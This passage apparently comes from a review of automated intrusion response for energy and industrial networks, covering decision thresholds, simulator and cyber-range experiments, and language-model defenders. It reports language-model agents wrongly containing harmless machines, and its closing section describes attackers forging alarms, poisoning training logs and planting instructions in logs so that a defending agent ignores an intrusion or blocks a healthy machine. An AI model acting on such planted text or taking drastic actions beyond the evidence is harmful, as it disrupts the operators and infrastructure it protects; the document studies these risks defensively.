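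Suppose an alarm about the substation has a 30% chance of being real. With the costs in the table, acting at once has an expected cost of 700,000 and waiting for a person has an expected cost of 1.2 million, so under the simple rule the software should disconnect the substation. Now suppose the software can first compare the substation's commands with the control room's work schedule. This check confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, and the delay adds 100,000 in damage if the attack is real. If the check confirms the attack, the software disconnects the substation. Otherwise, it leaves the case to a person. This lowers the expected cost to about 124,000.

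The check remains the best choice until the delay costs about 2.1 million. An intruder who is still exploring will not do that much harm in a minute, but one who has begun opening breakers might. The check is also worthless if no possible result would change the decision, for example when the action costs so little that the software would take it anyway.

Researchers usually extend this reasoning over many steps with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state describes what the intruder has done, and its observations give the defender uncertain clues about that state. At each step the defender chooses an action, incurs a loss and gets a new observation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the defender can condense the history into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The defender uses Bayes'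 theorem to update the belief after every observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy minimises the total expected loss.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies the model to a company's servers. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) applies it to a small industrial network that controls two water tanks.

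| | Hammar and Stadler | Le and Stadler |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether an intrusion has begun | The intruder's progress on three supervisory computers, the condition of both tanks, and the intruder's last action |
| Observations, every 30 seconds | Numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts | Numbers of data packets between parts of the network |
| Actions | Continue, or take the next of up to three defensive steps | Watch, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything |
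| Costs and rewards per step | A gain of 1 for maintaining service, a loss of up to 10 during an intrusion, and a reward for each defensive step that counters one | 10 for each corrupted tank, up to 3.5 for each compromised computer, 2 for each computer reset and 3 for each process reset |

Optimal stopping is a special case in which the defender decides only when to act. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that the best policy for a defender with a single action is to act once the probability that an intrusion has started passes a fixed threshold. This threshold differs from C/(C + L) because it allows for what the defender may learn by waiting.

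Hammar and Stadler extended the proof to several defensive steps taken in a fixed order. In their network, the defender first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally blocks the gateway, which cuts off the intruder and every customer. If heavier alert traffic is a sign of intrusion, each step requires at least as much certainty of an intrusion as the one before. This supports the common practice of escalating from mild responses to drastic ones.

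The learned policies stopped nearly all intrusions and seldom acted before one had begun, though they acted too early more often against stealthier attackers. They did much better than a rule of responding to every alert. However, an intrusion had a 1% chance of starting at each 30-second step of the simulation, which means about one every 50 minutes. Real intrusions are much rarer, so premature action would be far harder to avoid.

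In simulation, a policy that Le and Stadler trained by reinforcement learning consistently had lower costs than a threshold rule that weighed the current expected damage against the cost of a reset. This is presumably because the learned policy takes later steps into account and can reset a computer before the intruder reaches the tanks. Its costs came close to those of an idealised defender with full knowledge of the intruder's progress. But the costs used in the simulation favour action, because resetting a tank's process costs less than a third of what 30 seconds of corruption does. A burner that takes hours to restart would need very different figures. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet included operational safety.

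Some actions both reduce the risk and produce evidence. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a policy that responds to an unusual remote login by requiring a second proof of identity and recording the session. If engineering software then starts on a computer with no scheduled maintenance, the policy proposes decoy project files and closer checks on commands to controllers. None of these steps stops production, and a legitimate technician can keep working.

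Ghanem tested the approach on a simulated factory with 74 devices. Attackers reached the physical process in 3.3% of 1,000 episodes, compared with 7.1% under fixed rules that responded when a signal crossed a threshold. False positives fell from 22 to 11 a day. The simulation assumed reliable monitoring data, which many plants lack, so the advantage could be smaller in practice. Combining several weak signals before doing anything disruptive still seems sound.

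### Costs that nobody knows

Every result so far depends on costs that someone had to assign. Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, warn that trying to quantify everything usually misleads, and recommend relative scales. On their scale, an intruder who gains full control of a machine does 100 points of base damage, and responding takes 40 to 60 points. A simple network scan does 2 points of damage but takes 5 to respond to, so the defender should only log it.

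They also suggest a practical way to estimate C. The penalty for wrongly cutting off a legitimate user can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine. For an energy company, wrongly isolating a control room would then do roughly as much damage as an attacker isolating it. Engineers have often already studied such outages, whatever their cause.

Departments will still disagree because, as Ghanem notes, security, engineering, safety and operations staff value risk and availability differently. Ghanem argues that they have to negotiate the costs. Recovery planners face a similar choice. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) adds the time a repair takes to a penalty for leaving other machines waiting, and whoever sets the weight between the two decides much of what the software will do.

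A company can avoid setting some of these prices by limiting how often the software takes certain actions. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) proposes separate budgets for restoring machines, for responding without clear evidence of an attack, and for changing firewalls. In its simulated network, the software may restore machines at most 50 times per episode. A budget is easier to explain to a plant manager than a cost ratio, but it can run out during an attack, so the paper calls for a way to escalate when that happens.

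For actions that could endanger people or equipment, Ghanem keeps the limits outside the learned policy. A separate, simpler program checks each proposed action and replaces any forbidden one with a safe one, such as continuing to watch. A high penalty alone would make the policy less likely to choose a dangerous action, but the policy may still choose it if the estimate of p is badly wrong.

### Errors that occur together

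An obvious way to detect attacks more precisely is to require two imprecise detectors to agree. If each wrongly reacts to one harmless event in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will react to only one harmless event in a million. Together they would still catch 98% of attacks, and about 91% of their joint alarms would be real. That is easily enough to justify disconnecting the substation in the example.

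However, independence is a strong assumption. The burst of commands after a storm, for instance, may set off both detectors at once. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 2% of joint alarms are real. To keep that share above the 20% threshold, the second detector could repeat no more than about 4% of them. Ulvila and Gaffney found that using two detectors could cut the expected cost to less than a third of the expected cost with one, but they also assumed independent errors. A company that buys two products trained on similar data should measure how often they are wrong together before relying on their agreement.

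If a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) treats ten alerts from one faulty sensor as independent evidence, its estimated probability of an attack will soon approach 100%. A company also cannot estimate the cost of false shutdowns at many sites by multiplying the cost of one by the number of sites, because many sites disconnecting at once can destabilise a grid that would easily survive the loss of one.

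A person may also make the same errors as the software, especially if they see only the data that triggered the alarm. Human review is most valuable when the reviewer has information the detector lacks, such as that a supplier is on site to repair a pump. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used the same decision model in a Swedish cyber-range experiment and found that people handled false positives better than the software did (*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*).

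### Attackers who learn the threshold

Unlike a storm, an intruder can adapt when a utility adjusts its alarms. Ghanem points out that if a defence always reacts at the same level, attackers can probe for that level and stay below it. The detector's past record then overstates how many attacks it will catch. An intruder trying to cause a blackout might also set off alarms deliberately to trigger a needless disconnection. In that case the alarm is real, so p is high, but acting on it causes the damage.

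Hammar and Stadler assumed an attacker who follows a fixed script. Le and Stadler included an attacker who avoids recently reset machines, but they trained and tested their policies against the same three attack strategies, so their results provide little evidence of how the policies would perform against a fourth. A fuller treatment would use game theory, in which attacker and defender each choose a strategy in response to the other. Hammar and Stadler propose training both sides against each other, but caution that this has yet to be shown feasible in practice.

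Ghanem suggests adding some randomness to the defence, within safety limits, to make it harder for attackers to learn. This suits decoys and extra logging much better than it suits breakers, because dispatchers need to know in advance what their own protection will do.

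## Experiments that compare automated and human responders

Researchers seldom test human and software defenders on the same network under the same scoring rules. Nyberg and colleagues, most of them at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, did so in an experiment published in September 2026. The people caused far less disruption than the software. They limited the damage as well as the best program against one type of attacker, and somewhat less well against another.

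The experiment ran on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency also uses for military exercises. The network had 37 virtual machines and belonged to a fictional air delivery service, with a mail server, a payroll server and 16 office computers. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. Occasionally, a simulated administrator logged in to a machine remotely and ran commands, activity that can look much like an intrusion.

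An automated attacker called Lore had two hours in each run. In its guided setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server and ignored machines not on the way. In its exploratory setting, it picked targets more randomly and had more techniques to choose from. The only things a defender could do to a machine were switch it off or block its traffic to and from other parts of the network.

Three programs acted as responders. One followed a fixed rule and responded to every alert by switching off or blocking the machine concerned. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and one with alerts that had false positive and false negative rates of 1%. All three received new alerts every 30 seconds and could take one action each time. The team also ran the attack with no defence, and collected 134 runs in total. Separately, five people with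 experience of analysing logs did the same job, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

### What each defender cost

An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every 30-second step, the defender incurred a cost:

cost per step = confidentiality + integrity of each compromised machine + availability of each machine switched off + half the availability of each blocked machine

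The payroll server, for example, had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The penalty was 7 points per step if the attacker controlled it, 5 if the defender switched it off and 2.5 if the defender blocked it. Over two hours, or 240 steps, the totals were 1,680, 1,200 and 600 points. The office computers had the same ratings, so the penalty for switching off all 16 for one hour was 9,600 points, whether or not the attacker had reached any of them.

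The table gives the average costs with the simulated employees at work. Lower is better.

| Defender | Exploratory attacker: attack + defence = total | Guided attacker: attack + defence = total |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,806 + 1,069 = 2,875 | 2,141 + 815 = 2,956 |
| Agent trained with faulty alerts | 3,032 + 5,565 = 8,597 | 1,655 + 4,157 = 5,812 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 + 10,107 = 12,157 | 1,479 + 8,046 = 9,525 |
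| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 1,815 + 12,456 = 14,270 | 1,435 + 11,770 = 13,205 |
| No defence | 10,875 + 0 = 10,875 | 2,883 + 0 = 2,883 |

(One row is a point out because of rounding.)

The agent trained with perfect alerts was the most aggressive. Its attack cost was about the same as the people's against the exploratory attacker and a third lower against the guided one, but its defence cost was 12 to 14 times theirs. Against the guided attacker, it had about 700 fewer points of attack damage than the people and about 11,000 more points of defence cost from shutdowns and blocks. All three programs limited the guided attacker's damage better than the people did, so acting quickly on every suspicion did reduce damage, but it raised the defence cost by far more than it lowered the attack cost.

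An undefended network had a lower average penalty against the guided attacker than any defended one, including those defended by people, because this attacker compromised so few valuable machines. Of the three people who faced it, one did better than no defence, with 2,372 points, and two did worse, with 2,999 and 3,497. Against the exploratory attacker, leaving the network undefended led to a high penalty, but two of the three programs had even higher ones. A defender doesn't know at the outset which kind of attacker it faces, and only the people kept penalties low against both.

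### Why false alarms hurt the software most

Nyberg and colleagues measured false alarms by running the network without an attacker. On average, false alerts for a given type of attack step occurred in 1.7% of the 30-second intervals when the simulated employees were absent, and in 3.3% when they were working. Even these rates could add up to many false alerts, because there were many types of step, 37 machines and 240 intervals.

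Against the guided attacker, costs roughly doubled for the fixed rule and the more aggressive agent when the employees were present, and rose by 80% for the agent trained with faulty alerts. Most of the increase came from needless shutdowns and blocks, but the attack cost also rose for the fixed rule and the aggressive agent. The researchers suspect that Lore gained time while the software was busy with false alarms.

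The agent trained with a few wrong alerts waited in 94% of steps, compared with 85% for the agent trained without them, and its total cost was 40% lower against one attacker and 56% lower against the other. Its training error rate of 1% was still well below the rate on the range. Training only on true alerts does not reward caution, so a company buying such a product should ask what alerts the developer trained it on. Caution also had drawbacks, as the more cautious agent let the exploratory attacker into the office computers in some runs, and its total cost varied enormously from run to run.

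### How far the result carries

Only five people took part, but even the worst-performing of them lost just 3,497 points, while the best program lost an average of 5,812 against its easier attacker, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. A bigger concern is that these five may not resemble energy company staff on a night shift, since they presumably had nothing else to do for two hours and knew that an attack was likely.

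The people also had better information, because they could read the underlying logs while the programs received a summary that translated alerts into attack steps. The researchers designed this translation to miss as little as possible, so it passed on most alerts, whatever their cause. Part of the people's lead may therefore come from better information rather than better judgement. A program that could read the same logs, as language models now can, might do much better.

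Neither of the two commands turned a machine back on or restored its traffic, so a mistake in the tenth minute kept lowering the score until the end. Real security staff can often lift a quarantine within minutes. An undo command would probably have helped the software more than the people, because the software made more mistakes.

Alerts arrived every 30 seconds and attacks lasted two hours, so people also had time to think. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about responses to traffic floods or self-spreading wipers, which leave no such time. It used an office network, and its cost function included neither the hours a steam turbine can take to restart nor the damage an attacker could do to one. Including these two factors would shift the balance between automated and human responders in opposite directions.

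The reported mishaps are almost as instructive as the scores. The first version of the blocking command cut a machine off from the whole network, including the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on that machine. The simulated employees at first turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the software treated them as successful. For several rounds a fault left the attacker harmless, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it until a comparison with no defence revealed the mistake. The machine where every attack began was accidentally left unmonitored, and nobody noticed throughout the evaluation.

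Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

### Automatic patching in 2016

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest, explicitly penalised defensive downtime. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), describes how automated systems competed on an isolated network built for the purpose, scanning machines and installing patches without human help. Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016.

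A program's score in each round was its availability multiplied by a security score and by a third factor that rewarded attacks on rivals. The security score was 2 if no rival had broken into the program during that round and 1 if one had. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so it earned nothing in that round. A patch that slowed the program down or broke one of its functions could also lower its availability in every later round.

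Leaving aside the third factor, a working program earned 2 units per round if no rival broke into it and 1 if a rival did. A program that was offline for a patch earned 0. Patching before any attack therefore lost 2 units and gained 1 for each round of successful attacks it prevented. It was worthwhile only if the patch worked perfectly and rivals would otherwise have broken in for more than two rounds. Once a rival was inside, patching lost 1 unit and recovered that loss after one further round. The better a system could tell whether an attack was under way, the less downtime it needed.

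The winner, Mayhem, reportedly stalled for much of the second half of the contest and still finished first. Programs that it left unchanged kept earning points unless someone broke into them. The contest's penalty for downtime was artificial. In a plant, operators may have to wait for the next planned stop to patch a controller, and an automatic patch at any other time could do far more harm than the loss of one round.

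### The CAGE challenges

Since then, most research on learned defenders has been done only in simulators. The best-known simulators come from the CAGE challenges, public contests run by a defence research partnership of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), a single agent defended a small company network in the first two challenges, and several agents defended a network of drones in the third. In the fourth, held in 2024, five agents defended different parts of a larger network.

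In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning entry's early scores looked excellent. A perfect score was zero, and the agent lost 10 points for every step in which the operational server was compromised. Over 100 steps, it lost an average of 8.09 points against one attacker and 4.58 against another, both less than the penalty for losing the server for one step.

The strength of this evidence depends on the simulator, because a learning agent adapts to a simulator's faults as readily as to the real problem. *CybORG++* (2024) identifies faults in the software behind the second challenge. Several defensive actions did not work as intended, only some types of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and the defender sometimes received no sign of a break-in.

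The fourth challenge added false alarms and missed attacks. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) compared several defenders in this challenge over 100 episodes.

| Defender | Average score | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,650 | – |
| Standard learning, with a hand-made reward for each agent | −6,300 | 5% |
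| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard learning | −2,825 | 58% |
| One agent that works on any network layout | −2,048 | 69% |

Even random actions beat doing nothing here, unlike in the Swedish experiment. The simulated attacker does so much damage that almost any interference helps. A result such as "69% better than no defence" therefore depends on how destructive the attacker is.

The best agent in the table addresses the need to retrain a standard agent whenever somebody adds a computer. A standard agent needs retraining because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, matched to the machines it trained on. Dudman and Bull instead convert the computer network into a graph, which a neural network condenses into 70 numbers regardless of the computer network's size. The agent then chooses a general action, such as rebuilding the most compromised machine, and a simple rule finds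 that machine. It also acted less often, 6% to 7% of the time, against about a third of the time for the standard agents. But Dudman and Bull have tested it only in simulation, and they suggest trying it first as an adviser to people on a network with real alerts.

Scores in this challenge are weaker evidence than they seem. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the two agents researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP (about −191) and H-MARL Expert (about −131). Both score far better than anything in the table. In November 2026, they reproduced these scores and then examined the components.

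The agents did much worse when the attacker's behaviour changed. Rice and colleagues gave the simulated attacker the same actions as before but made it more likely to return to machines it already controlled and do damage there. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, about six times as much in each case. The network and alerts were the same, so the agents had largely learned to handle one opponent.

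Rebuilding a machine takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any order that an agent receives while it is busy. It still deducts a point if the discarded order was a rebuild. Both agents normally avoid this penalty by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues turned off H-MARL's check, its loss more than doubled, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step. Penalties for rebuilding, which the challenge's published reward tables do not list, make up 41% of KEEP's loss.

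Small differences between agents may also be due to chance. Two runs of the same agent on the same episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

For an operator, KEEP's error rate matters more than any of this. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its rebuilds were correct, so more than half were of machines that did not need rebuilding. The simulator gives only a small penalty for an unnecessary rebuild, but it would be a more serious problem for an engineer who lost a control-room display while the machine was rebuilt.

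### Ship and plant controls

Automated defenders are similarly sensitive to bad alerts in simulators of industrial equipment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) modelled the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. Two agents could contain a machine, taking it out of use to stop the infection from spreading, and then clean it and return it to service. They won by clearing every infection within 50 steps and lost if an infection reached critical equipment.

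With perfect alerts, the agents won almost every episode, in about three steps. When a quarter of alerts went missing, they still won more than 97.5% of episodes, in about six steps. When half went missing, the average episode lasted 23 steps, and when 90% went missing, nearly every episode ended in a draw. Performance declined fairly gradually, but the simulator did not yet include false alarms, so every alert the agents received was real.

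In the hardest version of the experiment in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), each machine had a 3% chance of a false alarm at every step, a quarter of real infections raised no alert, some alerts arrived late, and a quarter of defensive actions failed. The table shows average scores. A win adds 1, a loss subtracts 1, and infections and unnecessary containment reduce the score further.

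| Defender | Perfect conditions | Moderate errors | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, written with a security expert | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Standard learning | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Learning with extra guidance | – | – | 0.137 |

The fixed rule beat standard learning under all three conditions. The agent with extra guidance started on easy versions and moved on to harder ones, and it was blocked from actions that made no sense at that moment, such as sending a machine a new order before the last one had finished. With this guidance it beat the rule, but its score was still close to zero. The four kinds of error increased together, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from false alarms alone. Still, a product demonstration with clean alerts would give a plant manager almost no idea of how the product behaves when alerts contain errors.

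For factories, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* that a learned agent protected more machines than an automated playbook, took less disruptive actions, and coped better when the attacker changed its behaviour. This test was also simulated, and such results depend on the penalties the simulator assigns to actions and the information it gives the defender. In *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (2021), the penalty for rebuilding a server is only five times that for rebooting a workstation, and the defender always knows which controllers the attacker has disrupted. Plants that barely monitor their control networks have far less information.

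Some researchers have connected defenders to equipment that behaves like a grid. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) describes a testbed with a power-system simulator, an emulated communication network and physical protection relays. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) describes an agent that chooses when to activate a grid's protection schemes, with a separate check for unsafe operating conditions, and runs it on real-time simulations of three standard grid models. On such equipment, a wrong action shows up as a problem with voltage or power flow. The CAGE networks don't include a power system, so a defender's mistakes there can't cause a blackout.

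### From simulator to real network

In 2023, CSET listed transfer as one of the requirements for autonomous defence, meaning that an agent has to work in environments that differ from the one it trained in. Little evidence of transfer has accumulated since. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, did move an agent from a simple simulation to a real unmanned ground vehicle. But a single vehicle is a more orderly environment than a regional electricity company, where contractors come and go and much of the equipment may be decades old.

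The Swedish experiment is one of the more demanding tests of transfer so far, because its agents trained in a simulator and then faced a working network of full-size virtual machines. They handled changes in the network well. Randomly removing up to three machines before a run made no significant difference to any agent's score. The agents' reliance on alerts transferred badly. During the test, alerts about connections to other parts of the network never arrived because of a technical error, and false alerts were more common than in either agent's training.

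### Language models as incident responders

Language models may avoid some of these problems because they have general knowledge and need no training on a particular network. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a defender built on a language model that matched the strongest learned agent in the second CAGE challenge without retraining. Results are less encouraging in tests closer to an analyst's daily work.

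Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, asked four models from late 2025 to investigate and contain an intrusion within 15 steps. The simulated attacker sent a phishing email, used the stolen password, moved to another machine and tried to send data out. The models could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents.

| Model | Average step of first containment | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of incidents in which the model acted |
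|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless things. Barnes describes this as a failure of restraint rather than detection, and credits Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it investigated for longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong action. That credit seems generous given the last column, which shows that when Sonnet 4.5 acted, it was wrong about something nearly three-quarters of the time, much like the others. It mostly avoided errors by containing nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, all of which were real attacks.

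Only 38% to 54% of the models' containment actions came after they had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target. GPT-5.2 gained about six steps over Sonnet 4.5 by acting early, which might justify wrongly isolating a few laptops in an office but probably not machines in a control room.

Barnes's setup may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The instructions listed every containment tool, which could have encouraged the models to use them, and some of the logs contained text planted to mislead. On the other hand, every incident was real, so the test didn't measure what the models do when nothing is wrong, as is usually the case in a substation. It also included no human analysts. Newer models may well do better, and this is easy to test because the code is public.

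A model can also identify an intrusion correctly but fail to plan its complete removal. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a copy of the disk from each of ten compromised servers, along with the alerts from a security product, and asked for a report and a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% of the available marks, and no model found and planned repairs for everything on even one server. The models did well on whatever the alerts pointed to and worse on hidden footholds, such as a scheduled task that lets the intruder back in after a restart. On average, they detected 75% of the items classed as parts of the intrusion itself, but only 59% of those classed as footholds. Their plans tended to include the obvious first repair and omit the rest.

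For an energy company, an incomplete repair can be worse than no repair, because staff may reconnect a site that the intruder can still enter. But the models in this test only wrote plans, and a person could have caught the omissions.

### Acting on a live network

In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), a language model investigates and then requests action through a structured report. A simple program rejects the report if a field is missing or the requested action is not on an approved list, and otherwise blocks the network address in question. The system contained 13 of 18 simulated attacks. In four of the others, it rejected a malformed report, and in the remaining one the model decided that no action was necessary.

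When this system fails, it usually does nothing, which is the better way to fail in a control network as long as somebody gets the alarm. But the gate can't verify that a well-formed report is true. Barbieri and colleagues also planned to check that the target appears in the data given to the model, which would catch an invented address, but in the trials they applied this check only afterwards. Every trial contained an attack, and they did not measure how often the system would block harmless traffic. Their examples show how easily that could happen. A scheduled backup can look like stolen data leaving the network, and an update service can look like an intruder's control channel.

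Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set language models against each other, one attacking and one defending in real time. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets in undefended networks, and between 0% and 55% when there was a defender. The researchers counted captured machines but not interrupted services, so a defender that switched off half the network might have scored very well. Several of them work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges.

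In one of their experiments, on a simulated company network, a small specialised model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general model. It also removed malware that the larger model had left in place. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and then locked itself out of the machines it was defending, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took 45% fewer machines and progressed at about a third of the speed.

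Two other projects report gains over general-purpose language models. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a 23% cut in recovery time, and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) reports a rise of 18 to 31 percentage points in the rate of successful recovery. Both systems simulate the effects of possible responses before choosing one, which may take a long time in a complex network, according to the first paper. Because both were compared only with other models, the results show that the software is improving but not that it responds better than people do.

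Rehearsing a response on a copy of the network catches some harmful actions before they reach the real one. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) had language models write changes to the settings of firewalls, switches and routers, apply them to an emulated network running the manufacturers' own software, and replay the attack. One model proposed a change, a second turned it into commands and a third criticised the result. Of 583 attempts, 46.7% hindered the attack without breaking the network's connections. When a single model did everything, 10.7% of attempts succeeded.

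About 12% of the changes broke a connection, compared with about 6% without the critic's feedback. The feedback led to stricter settings, which stopped more attacks but sometimes blocked legitimate traffic too. The connection test was also lenient. It sent only one message to a machine on the local network and one request to a website, so a change could pass and still delay the readings that a burner controller depends on. Frydman and colleagues leave a person to move changes from the emulator to the real network. It is unknown whether the success rate would hold for industrial control systems.

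## How attackers can deceive or take over an automated defender

In most of these tests, the attacker targeted only the network, not the automated defender. A real intruder who knows that software can isolate a substation by itself has good reason to target the software too. The intruder could fake an attack to make the software disconnect healthy equipment, or hide a real attack so that it doesn't respond. An intruder who took control of the software would also gain whatever access the company had given it.

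### Faking an attack

An intruder who doesn't know how to operate the breakers can still disrupt an energy system by making healthy equipment look compromised, so that the automated defender isolates it. Suppose the defender isolates any machine that appears to be scanning the network. An intruder on an office computer might forge scanning traffic that seems to come from the SCADA server, and the defender would then cut off the server.

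False sensor readings can have the same effect. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how false pressure readings could lead a pipeline's controller to raise the pressure to a dangerous level, or could trigger a safety mechanism. Triggering the safety mechanism seems to take less skill, since intruders have done it by accident, and it would presumably be easier still for someone who intended it. In 2014, malware that could gather information about control networks reportedly set off an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. In 2017, a programming error in the malware used against a Saudi oil and gas plant put the safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down.

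*HunterAgent* (2026) measures how much forged traffic can mislead an AI tool that reconstructs an intruder's path from logs. In the baseline test, which already assumed that the intruder had wiped 30% of the logs, 90.4% of the tool's findings were correct. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew how the tool worked and added forged traffic records amounting to 5% of the total. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, so the share of wrong findings almost doubled. The tool only investigates, so a wrong finding wastes an analyst's time. If a company connected it to a playbook, a wrong finding could cause the playbook to isolate a machine that was not compromised.

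Such averages probably understate the danger. Accidental false positives affect all sorts of machines, but an attacker chooses the target, and one forged finding about a control-room server can do more harm than a hundred about office laptops. If an outsider could forge the alarm, a company setting the threshold for immediate action should therefore base C, the loss from an unnecessary action, on the most important machine the software is allowed to act on.

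One safeguard is to require confirmation from a second sensor. CISA suggests that operators check AI outputs against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against what they can see and hear themselves. A second sensor helps only if an intruder would have to break into a separate system to falsify it. If both data feeds pass through the same compromised server, the intruder can falsify both. A meter that staff read on the spot is much harder to fake, but they may not be able to read it in time to stop an attack.

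### Hiding an attack

An intruder who copies the records a company used to train its detector can train a similar model and adjust the attack until it looks ordinary. Cary and Cebul therefore urge plants to protect the data historian, the database that stores sensor readings and commands. They add that attackers could use the same technique to trigger false alarms until operators stop reacting to real ones.

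Intruders can also tamper with the records a model learns from. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter part of the historical logs and drop, delay or replay current data. On a grid, an intruder might not need to alter anything. The intruders in Ukraine were in the networks for months, so a model retrained during that time could have learned to treat their logins as normal.

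*HunterAgent* partly tests how well a second source of evidence compensates for missing data. The simulated attacker suppressed 10% of one log's records of newly started programs but left another log intact. The tool's detection rate fell from 81.5% to 76.9%, and the share of its findings that were correct fell by about two percentage points. The intact log apparently limited the damage, but this attacker only removed evidence. A defender that disconnects equipment also needs protection against forged evidence.

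### Instructions planted in the logs

A language-model agent can misread data as instructions. Security logs contain text from outsiders, such as file names and the contents of web requests. In a technique called prompt injection, an intruder adds a sentence to this text telling the agent to ignore the intrusion or block a particular machine. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that an agent may adopt the intruder's version of events, take steps outside its assignment, or pass invented evidence to an analyst who trusts it. If the agent keeps notes between incidents, a planted falsehood can also affect later decisions, a risk that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) calls memory poisoning.

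Pasquini and colleagues showed that such manipulation can work on agents that run computer systems. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), they sent requests that planted misleading data in the monitoring records, and the agents then compromised the systems they were supposed to maintain. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

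In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model recognises planted text. Most of them work for a security vendor. They hid 200 hostile prompts, some disguised by encoding or look-alike letters, in realistic log entries and mixed in 1,000 ordinary entries. The model judged the entries first on its own, then with a guard that uses further model calls to screen its inputs and outputs. The researchers also tried adding a filter with fixed rules and a small model that sends only suspicious entries to the full guard, both of which need less computation.

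| Protection | Planted text caught | Ordinary entries blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Full guard | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Fixed-rule filter, then full guard | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model, then full guard if suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

The guard clearly helps, but these figures may overstate how well it works. The test used prompts from public collections designed to make chatbots produce harmful content, and such prompts look out of place in a log. A plain sentence stating that the SCADA server is infected would look much more natural, so the guard might catch it less often. The test also measured whether the model recognised planted text, not whether it would have obeyed it.

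The 14-second delay on a single Apple computer hardly matters when an intruder needs half an hour to reach a second machine, but it is far too long to stop a script that is already opening breakers. The fast version avoids the delay but misses two in five planted prompts, so a company that wants the agent to act within a second has to accept much weaker protection.

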